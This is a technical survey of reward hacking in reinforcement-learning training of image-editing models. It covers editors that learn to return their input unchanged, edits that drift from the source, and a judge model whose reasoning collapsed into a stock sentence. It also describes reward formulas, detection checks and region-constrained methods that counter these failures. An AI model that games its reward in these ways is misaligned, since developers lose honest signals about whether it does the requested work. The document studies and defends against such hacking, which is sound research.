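Training on a judge's scores can make an editor worse. Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward, or a part of it that is easy to raise, without making the editor better at what its developers wanted. In image editing, the best-documented case is an editor that returns the user's picture almost unchanged, whatever the instruction.

Even without a reward, supervised training encourages an editor to copy its input, because a copy is nearly right whenever the requested change is small. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing*, saw this in Qwen-Image-Edit before they did any reward training of their own. Given a picture of an object and a picture of a scene to put it in, the editor sometimes just returned the scene. Copying becomes reward hacking if reward training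 makes it more common because the scores favor it. Noisy scores can also ruin an editor without raising its reward, and the result may look just as bad on a benchmark.

### An equal-weight reward that taught copying

Zhao and colleagues ran into the problem while training Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with DiffusionNFT. Their judge, FIRM-Edit-8B, gives each edit one score for execution (instruction following) and one for consistency (preservation), both from 1 to 5. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and at first simply averaged them. They then tried other ways of combining the same two scores:

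| Reward (e = execution, c = consistency) | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5e + 0.5c | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6e + 0.4c | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| e × (0.6 + 0.4c) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

With equal weights, the editor learned to return images nearly identical to its input. Semantic consistency, which includes instruction following, fell almost to zero on GEdit-Bench. Perceptual quality rose to the highest value in the table, probably because the grader rates quality from the output alone and an unedited image has no editing artifacts.

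The overall score shows roughly how far the collapse went. If every edit had scored 0.94 and 8.71, the overall score would be √(0.94 × 8.71), or 2.9. The actual score was 1.06, which means most edits got 0 for semantic consistency. The figures fit an editor that carried out about one request in seven reasonably well and returned the other images almost unchanged.

### When copying earns more than editing

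If the lowest score maps to 0 and the highest to 1, an unchanged image has e = 0 and c = 1, so its equal-weight reward is 0.5. An edit with e = 0.75 and c = 0.25 also earns 0.5. On FIRM's scales, that edit makes the requested change except for one subtle detail, but also makes, say, five small unrequested changes. Most users would prefer that edit to the unchanged image.

More generally, let the weights be w for execution and 1 − w for consistency. A copy earns 1 − w and an edit earns we + (1 − w)c, so copying pays better when

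(1 − c) / e > w / (1 − w)

The left side is the preservation an edit loses for each unit of instruction following it gains. With equal weights the threshold is 1, so copying beats any edit whose two scores sum to less than 1. With w = 0.6 the threshold rises to 1.5. The edit above then scores 0.55 and beats the copy, which scores 0.4, but an edit with e = 0.25 and c = 0.5 scores 0.35 and still loses.

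No value of w below 1 entirely removes the incentive to copy the input, because an edit that fails completely has e = 0 and scores lower than a copy if it changes anything. For every edit with e of at least 0.25 to score higher than a copy, however much damage it does, w must exceed 0.8. Preservation would then count for less than a fifth of the reward, which is a weak defense against over-editing.

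The collapse is puzzling because a good edit with e = 1 and c = 0.75 earns 0.875, well above the copy's 0.5, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 makes many good edits. Zhao and colleagues say it happened because consistency was much easier to raise than execution.

The way training compares edits probably helped push the model toward leaving images unchanged. DiffusionNFT scores each edit against the others in its group. When every attempt at a hard request fails, all have e = 0, so the sum ranks them by consistency alone and favors the edit that changed the image least. The same happens on easy requests when every attempt gets full marks for execution. If all the edits in a group become smaller over many updates, their relative scores don't suffer, because they are never compared with earlier edits.

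This would also explain why the total reward climbed steadily only under the multiplied rule in the last row of the table, as Zhao and colleagues report. The editor hacked only the consistency half of the reward, which lowered the total.

Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 left the editor a full point below its untrained score. The paper's main text attributes this to a milder form of the shortcut, but its appendix says the editor now neglected consistency. GEdit-Bench's semantic score can't show which explanation is right, because it is the lower of the marks for instruction following and over-editing.

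### Multiplying the scores

The rule that worked is

R = e × (0.6 + 0.4c)

Zhao and colleagues call this consistency-modulated execution. An unchanged image scores 0, and the damaged but useful edit scores 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525. If every attempt in a group fails, they all score 0, so nothing pushes the editor toward copying. Consistency also matters less as execution falls, because one unit of it adds only 0.4e to the reward, whereas in a sum it keeps its full weight even for an unchanged image.

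A geometric mean or a minimum would also give the copy nothing, but these rules treat other edits very differently:

| Edit | e | c | Equal sum | e × (0.6 + 0.4c) | √(e × c) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged image | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint edit, nothing else touched | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Good edit, much damage elsewhere | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
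| Complete edit, everything else different | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean gives high rewards to faint edits. Going from no edit to a faint one earns half of the maximum reward, and the faint edit scores higher than the good but damaging one. The minimum depends only on the lower of the two scores, so if every edit in a group has c = 0.25, following the instruction more closely earns no extra reward.

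The multiplied rule has the opposite weakness. A complete edit that destroys the rest of the picture scores 0.60, higher than the good edit that keeps some of the picture. An editor could raise its reward by over-editing, though FIRM's results show no sign that it did. Zhao and colleagues compared their rule only with weighted sums, so there is no experimental evidence that it beats the other two rules.

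The effect of these rules also depends on the lowest possible score. Miao and colleagues take the geometric mean of five scores from 1 to 5, then rescale the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a copy of the scene gets 5 for scene preservation and image quality and 1 for everything else. The geometric mean is the fifth root of 25, about 1.9, which becomes 0.23 after rescaling. A plain average would give 0.40, so the geometric mean lowers the copy's reward, but a score of 1 does not reduce it to zero as a score of 0 would.

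No formula can correct a judge that gives a barely visible edit a high execution score. If the judge gives 4 out of 5 to a car with a slight red tint and finds nothing else changed, the multiplied rule gives a reward of 0.75. A properly red car with e = 1 and c = 0.25 gets only 0.70. Judges do make errors this large. In one example from Miao and colleagues, an editor put a watch on a runner's wrist with its face turned sideways, and several scoring methods still gave the edit between 4.4 and 5 out of 5.

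*JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes an editor trained with a similar rule, which keeps the reward low whenever instruction following is low. A separate naturalness reward measures how well the output matches a caption of the desired result, so an unchanged image should score poorly on that too. Reward training raised the editor from 8.09 to 8.28 on GEdit-Bench's English instructions, from 7.75 to 8.13 on the Chinese ones, and from 4.40 to 4.46 on ImgEdit. The paper has no comparison run with a plain sum, so these results show only that an instruction-first reward is compatible with solid gains on an already strong editor.

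### Copying under other rewards

A similarity score can also teach an editor to copy its input. In *ProductConsistency*, Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) wanted an editor that places a product in a new scene without altering its shape, logo or label. One reward they tried cut the product out of the source image and the edit, turned each cutout into a vector with the image model SigLIP-2, and measured how similar the vectors were. The comparison excluded the background, so in principle the editor was free to change it, but the editor learned to reproduce the input image.

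The table compares that reward with the untrained editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, and with the reward that Khanna and colleagues eventually chose. The last three columns are scores out of 10 from GPT-5.1, which was not used in the training.

| Reward | Similarity to the source product (DINO) | Product consistency | Aesthetics and instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.708 | 8.46 | 8.25 | 8.10 |
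| Similarity of the cutouts | 0.880 | 9.09 | 5.39 | 7.90 |
| Similarity of captions | 0.799 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.71 |

The overall score, an average of three scores including text fidelity, fell by only 0.20 for an editor that Khanna and colleagues call unusable for advertising. Two of the three scores rose because an unchanged copy of the input image keeps the product and its lettering intact.

The caption reward has a vision-language model describe the product in the edited image and compares that description with the original one. An unchanged copy of the input should score close to the maximum here as well. The difference is probably that many proper edits do too, because a caption leaves out lighting, angle and exact pixels, so an editor gains little by copying the input exactly. Khanna and colleagues combined the caption reward with one for legible text, which a copy would also satisfy,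 so the combined reward does not rule out copying.

Miao and colleagues observed copying even with a reward that used no weights or similarity scores. They normally ask a judge about five qualities one at a time. When they replaced this with one joint judgment, the editor learned to return the background scene. Scene preservation rose from 4.37 to 4.86 out of 5, while instruction following fell from 3.66 to 1.42. This probably happened because the judge scored nearly everything highly. Direct scoring, which also seems to be a joint judgment, gave an average reward of 0.95 out of 1, leaving almost no room to penalize a copy.

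### Edits that drift away from the source

*UniWorld-V2* documents the opposite hack, in which edits drift away from the source image. The UniWorld team trained Qwen-Image-Edit for the same number of steps with judges of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The drift occurred with the 3B judge, and the 7B judge reduced it.

The general part of the team's scoring prompt does not mention the rest of the image, which makes this hack easy to understand. Unless a task's own requirements cover it, a judge can give full marks to an edit that turns the car red but also changes the street. A larger model may check the street without being asked.

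The UniWorld team looked for the cause in the spread of the rewards. The spread collapsed early in training with the 3B and 7B judges but stayed wide with the 32B judge. The team takes a narrow spread to mean that the editor has stopped exploring, and concludes that larger judges reduce reward hacking. But the spread also narrows when an editor succeeds, since twelve good edits of one request should all score near the top. The team's group filter discards groups with high and nearly equal rewards for this reason.

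The benchmark results also give little support to the claim about size. The 7B judge, which supposedly allowed hacking, still improved the editor on GEdit-Bench and did almost as well as the 32B judge. With the newer Qwen3-VL models, Zhao and colleagues' 8B judge produced a slightly better editor than their 32B judge on GEdit-Bench. On ImgEdit, the editor trained with the 8B judge scored 4.36, while the one trained with the 32B judge scored 4.28, below the untrained editor's 4.35. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the 8B and 32B judges tied at 0.68.

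Luo and colleagues warn that using models as large as Qwen2.5-VL-72B directly as rewards often causes unstable training or collapse. Although the gaps between judges are small and the papers use different prompts and model families, a larger judge from the same family does not reliably prevent hacking. The 3B model may be too weak to work as a judge.

### The disputed rerun of UniWorld's reward

The UniWorld team reports that its reward, which reads a score from the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, raised Qwen-Image-Edit-2509's score from 7.54 to 7.76. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same editor with the same kind of reward and the same judge, that score fell to 4.06, and the editor's ImgEdit score fell from 4.35 to 2.75.

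The editor in the rerun must have been producing damaged pictures rather than copies, because perceptual quality dropped from 7.86 to 5.05 and copying would have kept it high. Zhao and colleagues blame noisy scores that don't match human preferences. They also say the reward rose consistently only under their own rule, which suggests the rerun did not end in a successful hack, since that would have raised the reward.

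Several differences between the two set-ups could explain the gap:

- **Requests.** The UniWorld team's prompt includes requirements written for each type of request. Zhao and colleagues took their requests from ShareGPT-4o-Image and don't say whether they wrote such requirements. Without them, the judge would have much less to go on.
- **Training settings.** Zhao and colleagues used fewer requests per update than the UniWorld team, with more edits of each, and don't say whether they kept the group filter. Their set-up worked well with their own reward, so it wasn't broken in general, but it may have suited that reward better.
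- **Chance.** Both results seem to come from single runs, and reward training sometimes collapses for reasons that a second run would not repeat.

Results from other teams support UniWorld's. Miao and colleagues adapted the token-probability reward to their task, which has two input pictures, and it raised the same editor's score from 0.56 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Khanna and colleagues tested a Qwen editor labeled Edit-R1, apparently UniWorld's, and GPT-5.1 scored it 8.36, against 8.10 for the newer Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. So the method can work, but the rerun suggests it is fragile when someone else applies it to different data. Running both rewards on both sets of requests, several times each, would show where the fragility comes from.

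### Artifacts, sameness and stock phrases

Text-to-image models have no source image to copy, so they hack rewards in other ways. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt, and found that all of them led to unrealistic artifacts that still scored highly. Adding a second reward that penalizes artifacts reduced the problem.

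Zhao and colleagues saw an odder version when they rewarded a text-to-image model only for following the prompt. For short prompts that just named objects, the model drew black shadows of them, and the judge accepted these as the right objects. Their fix has the same form as the one for editing: instruction following × (0.4 + 0.6 × image quality).

Editors are vulnerable to this kind of hack too. FIRM's execution prompt tells the judge to ignore rendering quality and realism, and its consistency prompt allows slight differences in sharpness, so an editor that sharpened every picture a little too much would lose nothing on either score. FIRM's results show no sign of this, and perceptual quality rose. But EditReward is known to favor saturated colors, so it would reward oversaturation, a similar fault.

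Flow-GRPO uses a penalty to guard against loss of variety in text-to-image generation. This loss is harder to notice in editing because attempts at the same request already look alike.

Judges can also hack the reward in their own training. Qu and colleagues trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for accurate scores. When they skipped an initial stage of supervised training on written reasoning, its accuracy reward rose, but its reasoning became a stock sentence about detail, realism and composition, followed by a score. This happened less often on edited images than on generated ones. A developer could not use such explanations to find out why the judge scored an edit highly.

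### Detecting a hack

Developers can test whether a reward encourages copying before any training by adding the source image to each group of edits and scoring it like the others. If it often beats real edits, the reward needs fixing. A second test image, with the right change but a ruined background, checks for over-editing in the same way. These tests take one or two extra judge calls per request, and they would have revealed the copying incentive in the equal-weight sum on any request that the editor handles poorly.

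During training, separate curves for each score are more useful than the total. FIRM's collapse shows up as high consistency with poor execution, and averaging the two scores hides it. Tracking the DINO or LPIPS distance between the edit and its source also helps, because this distance doesn't depend on the judge. A distance shrinking toward zero suggests copying, and a growing one suggests drift. The distance is ambiguous on its own, since an editor that gets better at leaving the background alone also moves closer to the source. Copying is easiest to detect on restyling requests, where almost every pixel should change.

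A judge that wasn't used in training can provide a check on the final editor. Miao and colleagues trained with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge and graded with the stronger Qwen3.5-plus to show that their gains weren't hacking. The overall gain was 0.13 with the training judge and 0.12 with the held-out one. But the score for harmony, meaning how plausibly the inserted object sits in its scene, rose by 0.98 with the training judge and by 0.41 with the held-out one. The two judges may use the scale differently, but a gap of that size would be expected if the editor had partly learned to exploit the training judge's blind spots. Both judges are also Qwen models and may share some of those blind spots. In a human comparison, 12 expert evaluators preferred the trained editor to the original 65% of the time.

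A held-out judge helps detect reward hacking only if it measures the quality that the hack sacrifices. When Khanna and colleagues' editor began copying the input image, GPT-5.1's scores for product consistency and text rose, and only the score that included instruction following revealed the copying.

Li and colleagues used scores from PreserveReward, which judges only preservation, as a reward for Qwen-Image-2.1, and then graded the results only on preservation. With the 27B judge, the editor's score rose from 8.83 to 9.02 out of 10 on GEditBench v2 and from 3.67 to 4.07 out of 5 on KRIS-Bench. An unchanged image would get full marks on both. The scores are too far from the maximum for the editor to have collapsed into copying, but they would rise in the same way if it had merely learned to change less. Ruling that out would require a score for instruction following.

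## Training that protects the unedited region

Reward training usually makes an editor better at following instructions, but it can make it worse at leaving the rest of the picture alone. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-GRPO*, measured both effects on FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] after training with UniWorld's Edit-R1. The GEdit-Bench score rose from 6.04 to 6.84. Outside the edited region, the share of pixels that stayed nearly the same fell from 57.6% to 52.0%, and PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) fell from 22.4 to 19.5 decibels. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of how similar two pictures are, and a drop of this size means that the average squared difference between them nearly doubled.

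Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEdit*, found a larger drop for the same editor with their own masks, from 24.2 to 19.0 decibels. They also had 30 volunteers, mostly computer vision researchers, rank edits of 100 pictures, and the volunteers ranked the Edit-R1 versions of both Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 below the original models. UniWorld's own user study had favored the trained Kontext, but its participants judged instruction following and image quality, while Wu and colleagues showed theirs the edit region and told them to consider unnecessary changes outside it.

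The vision-language model that produces such rewards barely detects damage to the unedited region. Wu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to rate background preservation on 100,000 pairs of pictures, gave it the mask, and told it to judge pixel differences strictly. Its ratings correlated at 0.04 with PSNR and −0.02 with SSIM, while PSNR and SSIM correlated at 0.70 with each other. Some disagreement is reasonable, since shifting a picture by two pixels ruins its PSNR but hardly matters to a person. However, the model also gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to some pairs with very low PSNR.

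### One score for the whole picture

Even a perfect judge would not fully protect the unedited region, because Flow-GRPO turns the judge's score into one advantage per edit and applies it to every position in the latent. Suppose one attempt at "make the car red" paints the car perfectly but alters the street, and another leaves the street alone but barely tints the car. If both receive the group's average reward, both advantages are 0, and the editor learns nothing from the well-painted car or the unchanged street.

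Credit assignment means working out which part of an outcome earned the reward. In *SpatialFlow-GRPO*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) call Flow-GRPO's approach the spatial uniformity assumption. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) divides credit among denoising steps but not among parts of the image.

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) add in *Region-Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization for Flow-Based Image Editing* that random exploration makes the problem worse. The noise that makes the edits in a group differ changes the unedited region as well as the edited one. If the instruction-following and preservation parts of the reward vary independently within a group, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, only a fifth of the variance in the total reward comes from instruction following. The advantages then mostly rank the edits by how well they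 preserve the unedited region, and much of that ranking is due to chance.

### Confining exploration to the edit region

Region-Constrained GRPO, the method from Ouyang and colleagues, takes a mask for each training example as input rather than finding the edit region itself. It needs no mask after training.

It builds on Neighbor GRPO, which keeps the sampler deterministic and varies only the starting noise. Neighbor GRPO draws one noise grid ε* and mixes some fresh noise δ_i into it for each edit:

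ε_i = √(1 − σ²) ε* + σ δ_i

The squares of the two factors add up to 1, so each ε_i is still ordinary Gaussian noise. Region-Constrained GRPO replaces σ with a value α that is large inside the mask and close to 0 outside it. For example, if α is 0.5 inside the mask and 0.05 outside, the fresh noise has 100 times less variance in the background.

All the edits in a group then start with almost the same noise for the street. If the street still differs between two edits, one of them has probably spilled over into it, which a preservation score should penalize. The method is weaker against faults that all the edits share, such as a slight color shift across the whole picture, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

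A deterministic sampler provides no step probabilities, so Neighbor GRPO constructs a substitute from distances. It reruns one edit with the current weights and measures the distance d_i from the rerun to each stored edit i at the same step:

π(i) = exp(−d_i² / 2) / Σ_j exp(−d_j² / 2)

GRPO's clipped objective uses the ratio of an edit's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and training on it moves the model toward edits with high advantages. When the edit is small, a plain distance over the whole image would mostly measure the background, so Ouyang and colleagues scale the distances inside and outside the mask separately.

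Controlling the starting noise does not stop an edit from spreading later in sampling. For that, Ouyang and colleagues add a reward based on cross-attention, the weights that link each word of the instruction to each patch of the picture:

ACD = (average attention per patch inside the mask) / (average attention per patch in the whole picture)

Attention concentration density is the share of attention that falls inside the edit mask, divided by the share of the picture that the mask covers. If the mask covers 10% of the picture and receives 30% of the attention, the density is 3, while evenly spread attention gives 1. The training reward is this density, averaged over the last few attention layers and all sampling steps, plus a reward from EditScore. The density is not computed from the finished picture, so it is only a proxy for whether the edit stays inside the mask.

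The table shows an ablation on Kontext, evaluated on the 2,465 requests in the CompBench test set that add, remove or replace objects. The second column measures how well the edited area matches a description of the target.

| Version of Kontext | Match to target | Background PSNR | Background LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.03 | 24.59 | 0.071 |
| GRPO, noise everywhere | 21.56 | 24.38 | 0.075 |
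| GRPO, noise everywhere, attention reward | 21.55 | 24.88 | 0.064 |
| GRPO, noise inside the mask | 21.57 | 24.95 | 0.060 |
| GRPO, noise inside the mask, attention reward | 21.59 | 25.53 | 0.052 |

Ordinary GRPO produced nearly all of the gain in matching the target but slightly damaged the background. Confining the noise and rewarding concentrated attention each raised PSNR by about half a decibel, and together they raised it by 1.15 dB.

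Qwen-Image-Edit's PSNR also rose by about 1 decibel. Its reported SSIM rose from 0.772 to 0.973, which is hard to believe given the small PSNR gain and an LPIPS still worse than Kontext's without this training.

Scores on GEdit-Bench, graded by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose only slightly, from 6.28 to 6.35 for Kontext and from 7.49 to 7.67 for Qwen-Image-Edit. In 800 trials that showed several editors' outputs side by side, people chose the trained version of Qwen-Image-Edit 23.0% of the time and the original 12.8%. For Kontext, the figures were 19.9% and 15.0%.

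### Separate objectives inside and outside the mask

Edit-GRPO uses a language model to extract what to edit from the instruction, and the segmentation model SAM 3 to outline it in both the source and edited images. The edit region is the union of the two outlines, so it covers removed objects as well as added ones. This may leave a loophole, because an editor that draws an oversized object also enlarges the area exempt from preservation.

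Xu and colleagues then give each edit two rewards. The semantic reward combines a token-probability score like UniWorld's, from Qwen3-VL-32B, with a CLIP score for whether the picture changed in the direction of the instruction. The preservation reward covers only the area outside the region:

r_pres = 4 × (1 − average pixel difference) + 2 × SSIM − LPIPS

Flow-GRPO's step probability is a product over all positions in the latent, so its logarithm is a sum that can be split at the edge of the mask. Xu and colleagues average the log-probabilities separately inside and outside, compute a separate group advantage for each reward, and train on

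L = 0.5 · L_sem + 1.0 · L_pres + β · KL

where L_sem is Flow-GRPO's clipped loss for the inside and L_pres the one for the outside. In the example with the two cars, training now makes the first attempt's car and the second attempt's street more likely. The vision-language judge still scores the whole picture, but its score affects only the edit region.

Xu and colleagues trained Kontext with different parts of this objective. GPT-4.1 graded the results on GEdit-Bench:

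| Training objective | GEdit-Bench overall | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | Background pixels nearly unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.04 | 6.58 | 7.43 | 57.6% |
| Semantic reward only | 6.44 | 7.02 | 7.29 | 52.5% |
| Preservation reward only | 5.09 | 5.42 | 7.76 | 64.1% |
| Both rewards, one combined score | 6.15 | 6.63 | 7.54 | 57.9% |
| Both rewards, separate by region | 6.34 | 6.81 | 7.56 | 60.3% |

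The last two rows use the same rewards, so they isolate the effect of credit assignment. Separating the rewards by region improved both instruction following and preservation. The 0.19 gain in the overall score is about as large as chance alone can produce on this benchmark, but all four preservation measures also improved.

Most of the gain came from the pixel-difference term, which raised the share of unchanged pixels from 53.5% to 60.3%. The term rewards almost that same quantity, so the improvement in LPIPS, from 0.192 to 0.185, is a better guide to the size of the gain.

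### Pulling the background back to the source

CoCoEdit uses DiffusionNFT, which has no step probabilities to split. Wu and colleagues collected about 40,000 requests for local edits, used Qwen2.5-VL-72B and SAM 2 to mark the edit regions, and widened the masks to leave room for new shapes. Their reward is 0.8 times a vision-language model's score plus 0.2 times the similarity between the source and edited backgrounds, measured by PSNR and SSIM.

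They also add two penalties to the loss itself:

L = r · (L⁺ + λ₁ · max(0, D_out − 0.001)) + (1 − r) · (L⁻ + λ₂ · max(0, τ − D_in))

L⁺ and L⁻ are DiffusionNFT's two usual terms, and r is the reward weight. D_out is the distance between the source latent and the picture implied by v⁺, measured outside the mask. The D_out penalty pulls the background toward the source, mostly on high-reward edits. D_in is the distance between the source and the picture implied by v⁻, measured inside the mask. Wu and colleagues intend the D_in penalty as a "minimum effort" rule that makes the editor change more when a low-reward edit has changed too little.

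As written, though, the second penalty can push the edit back toward the source, because DiffusionNFT constructs v⁻ to move in the opposite direction from the trained network. Suppose a value inside the mask is 0 in the source and 1 in the old model's edit, with β = 1. If the trained network's value is x, the picture implied by v⁻ has the value 2 − x. Pushing 2 − x further from 0 lowers x below 1, back toward the source. The threshold τ is the distance between the sampled edit and the source inside the mask, so for an attempt that changed nothing, τ is 0 and the penalty disappears.

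The ablation on Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 nevertheless shows a small gain in the intended direction:

| Training objective | GEdit-Bench overall | Background PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.56 | 19.5 |
| Vision-language score only | 7.74 | 18.2 |
| With similarity reward | 7.73 | 20.2 |
| With background penalty as well | 7.69 | 22.6 |
| With minimum-effort penalty as well | 7.75 | 22.3 |

The final 0.06 gain in the overall score could easily be chance. The preservation gain is much larger, and LPIPS and DINO similarity also improved, although neither was used in training.

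### Reward, noise or loss

Protecting the background through the reward is the easiest option because it leaves the learning rule unchanged. It also had the smallest effect in Edit-GRPO's ablation, where the combined score only returned preservation to about its untrained level. In CoCoEdit, the similarity reward added 1.9 decibels and the loss penalty added another 2.5.

Changing the noise gives a cleaner comparison between edits but affects only the starting point. Changing the loss is the most effective approach, probably because CoCoEdit's penalty compares the background directly with the source and can therefore correct a fault that every edit in the group shares. The PSNR gains are comparable only within each paper, because untrained Kontext scores 24.2 on GEdit-Bench with CoCoEdit's masks but 22.4 with Edit-GRPO's.

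A drawback of intervening in the loss is that training treats the mask as correct. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that bad masks can destabilize training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SGA-Flow-GRPO*, object to hard masks for this reason and because credit changes abruptly at the edge. They instead multiply the advantage at each position by a smooth weight between 0 and 1, computed from the reward's gradient. These weights are always positive, so they can't reward the car and penalize the street in the same picture. The paper tests the method only on text-to-image generation.

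SpatialFlow-GRPO uses boxes instead of outlines. Its 8B reward model, SFReward, draws a labeled box around each edited object and scores each box and the background separately. Training compares boxes with the same label across a group. With region advantages alone, OmniGen2 reached 6.92 on GEdit-Bench, slightly below the 6.99 from plain Flow-GRPO with the same judge. It reached 7.29 after Yang and colleagues mixed in the whole-image advantage, phased in the region scores gradually and gave small regions more weight. The gain over Flow-GRPO was larger on their test of two to five simultaneous edits, where OmniGen2 scored 6.41 untrained, 7.52 with Flow-GRPO and 8.11 with SpatialFlow-GRPO.

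### Edits without a clear region

All these methods need a region outside which nothing should change, and many ordinary requests don't have one.

If the request is to remove a man and the mask covers only his body, it misses his shadow. Outside the mask, a pixel-based preservation reward is highest if the shadow stays. CoCoEdit widens the mask, which helps with a short shadow but not with a long one or a reflection in a window across the street. Ouyang and colleagues list lighting and reflections as a limitation of their method.

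Moving an object changes the image at both its old and new positions. Edit-GRPO's union of outlines should cover both. CoCoEdit locates the object in the source image unless the request is to add something, so if a cup moves across a table, the loss pulls the cup's new position back toward an empty tabletop.

Restyling, relighting or changing the viewpoint alters the whole picture, so even a perfect edit can have a very low PSNR. Researchers mostly leave such requests out. CoCoEdit trains only on local edits, and Xu and colleagues exclude style, tone and text changes from their preservation measurements. On style requests in GEdit-Bench, Kontext improved only from 5.69 to 5.76 with CoCoEdit but reached 6.55 with UniWorld's Edit-R1. Part of that difference may come from the requests used in training. However, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 scored slightly higher on style with CoCoEdit (6.99) than with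 Edit-R1 (6.94).

A judge that can reason about the scene could handle these cases without a mask, which is also the argument behind Li and colleagues' PreserveReward. Chen, Huang and colleagues tried this with ARRO, a method described in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026). For each edit, a vision-language model lists the requested changes that are missing and any unrequested changes. A language model merges the lists for the whole group of edits into one checklist, leaving out anything the instruction implies, and the vision-language model checks every edit against it. The two rewards are the negative counts of missing and unrequested changes, and training normalizes them separately.

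ARRO raised Kontext's average EditScore across four benchmarks from 5.21 to 5.88. Scores rose for some edits that are hard to mask, from 2.51 to 4.09 for moving objects and from 5.09 to 6.39 for changes the instruction only implies. They also rose by 0.55 for style and 0.79 for tone, but fell slightly for removal.

The evidence on preservation is weaker. Change outside the target fell by 8.4%, but it also fell by 6.8% in a version that Chen and colleagues trained on EditScore's own instruction-following and preservation scores. That version seems to have failed overall, since its average EditScore dropped to 3.78, so beating it in a human comparison is weak evidence.

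### Whether protection brings back the reluctance to edit

Rewarding background preservation can make an editor change too little unless another reward balances it. Edit-GRPO's preservation-only run had lower semantic consistency and higher perceptual quality, a milder form of FIRM's copying collapse. When Wu and colleagues weighted the vision-language and similarity rewards equally, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 eventually stopped editing. They attribute this to the similarity score being more sensitive than the vision-language score, so that small changes to the image affected the reward more reliably than better editing did. Training was stable with a similarity weight between 0.1 and 0.3.

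ARRO failed when Chen and colleagues rewarded only the absence of unrequested changes. After about 170 updates, the editor produced pure noise, and the judge listed no unrequested changes in it. An unchanged copy of the input should have earned the same reward, so rewarding preservation doesn't always lead to copying.

With balanced objectives, none of the region methods lowered the overall editing score below the untrained editor's. On GEdit-Bench, the comparison with unprotected reward training is less favorable for Kontext:

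| Editor | Protection method | Untrained | UniWorld Edit-R1 | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | Edit-GRPO | 6.04 | 6.84 | 6.34 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | CoCoEdit | 6.29 | 7.11 | 6.94 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | Edit-GRPO | 7.70 | 7.77 | 7.83 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | CoCoEdit | 7.56 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

Protecting the unedited region did not lower the Qwen editor's scores, but Kontext lost between a fifth and three-fifths of its gain from Edit-R1. Kontext's largest loss under CoCoEdit was on portrait retouching, where it scored 6.01, compared with 6.79 under Edit-R1. On adding objects, it scored higher under CoCoEdit, at 7.78 compared with 7.50. Portrait retouching may suffer because a new expression or pose affects more of the picture than the mask covers. Some of Edit-R1's lead may also come from bolder edits that cause background damage the grader misses.
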